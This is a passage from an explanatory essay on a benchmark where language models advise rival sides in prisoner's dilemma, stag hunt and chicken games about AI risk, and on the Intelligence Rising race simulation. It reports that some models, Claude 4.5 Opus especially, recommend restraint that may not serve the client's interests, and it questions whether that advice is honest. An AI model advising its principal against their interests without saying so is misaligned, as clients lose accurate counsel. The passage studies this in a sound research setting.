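
Each of 15 models advised both sides separately. The first three columns of numbers below show how often a model's two recommendations led to the best combined outcome, which is mutual restraint except in some games of chicken. The last column shows how often the model named the right game when asked.

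| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Named the right game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 72% | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 71% | 11% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% | – |

Recognizing the game and cooperating in it are separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4.1 Fast identified the game equally often, but in prisoner's dilemmas one usually recommended restraint to both sides and the other almost never did. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored well on cooperation but identified the game less often than random guessing would.

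Real rivalries are harder to classify than these stories, because GPT-5.1 wrote each story to fit one game and discarded the ambiguous ones. Its earlier matching of risks to games is better evidence of how hard classification is. It judged that each risk could fit three of the six games on average, although the researchers had told it to be generous. A description of a danger seldom settles how the parties rank the outcomes. The six games also leave out deadlock, which Cobben and colleagues count as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would notice that both of its clients would rather race.

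A high score in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that a model's advice is honest either. Claude 4.5 Opus produced mutual restraint in 98 percent of these stories, but never when the researchers showed only the payoffs. In that version, the models on average chose mutual racing 91 percent of the time. Opus evidently understood the incentives, so something in the stories, perhaps the people who would be harmed, changed its recommendation. Its advice is honest only if the client also cares about those people.

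Recommending restraint can also hurt a client when the other side uses a different advisor. Cobben and colleagues paired the recommendations of different models and found that Opus's success rate in prisoner's dilemmas fell by 44 points on average. Its clients often held back while the other side raced. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give different advice. But any advisor that recommends restraint regardless of what the rival's advisor does would have the same problem.

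### Promises, mediators and broken agreements

Cobben and colleagues also gave six models versions of the stories with promises and agreements added. In chicken, the share of stories that ended in mutual racing rose from 6 to 26 percent when each side heard that the other intended to yield. It rose to 38 percent when each side learned that the other had signed a binding contract to yield but was not bound itself. An honest advisor with the same information would also have recommended racing.

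A trusted mediator who privately told each side what to do helped most, raising the share of best outcomes across all six games by 31 points, to about 93 percent. But the prompt described the mediator as respected and expert, and the mediator always recommended the move that led to a good joint outcome. The gain may therefore show little more than that models follow advice from an authority. To use this approach, rival governments would first have to agree on a mediator they both trusted.

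People have tried to negotiate such agreements in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams lead the United States, China and large technology companies in a race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Each turn, teams commit to their actions before seeing what the others have done, and they may keep some actions secret. Facilitators then decide what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

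When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI in the same final turn. The side that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying.

States that began negotiating only near the end usually failed to find terms that suited both, and hasty deals often broke down into cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on thorough verification.

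These are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth colleague. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also push players toward racing, because each team has its own victory conditions and companies run ahead by design unless governments act early. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and such players may expect a race before the game starts. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often real agreements would fail. They are more useful for finding moves that a two-by-two payoff table leaves out, such as bribing a rival's researchers or nationalizing a company.

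The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome depends on an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement guaranteed Western states' autonomy. A state that believed this guarantee would risk less by holding back alone, but it would have to trust the winner to keep the promise after the race.
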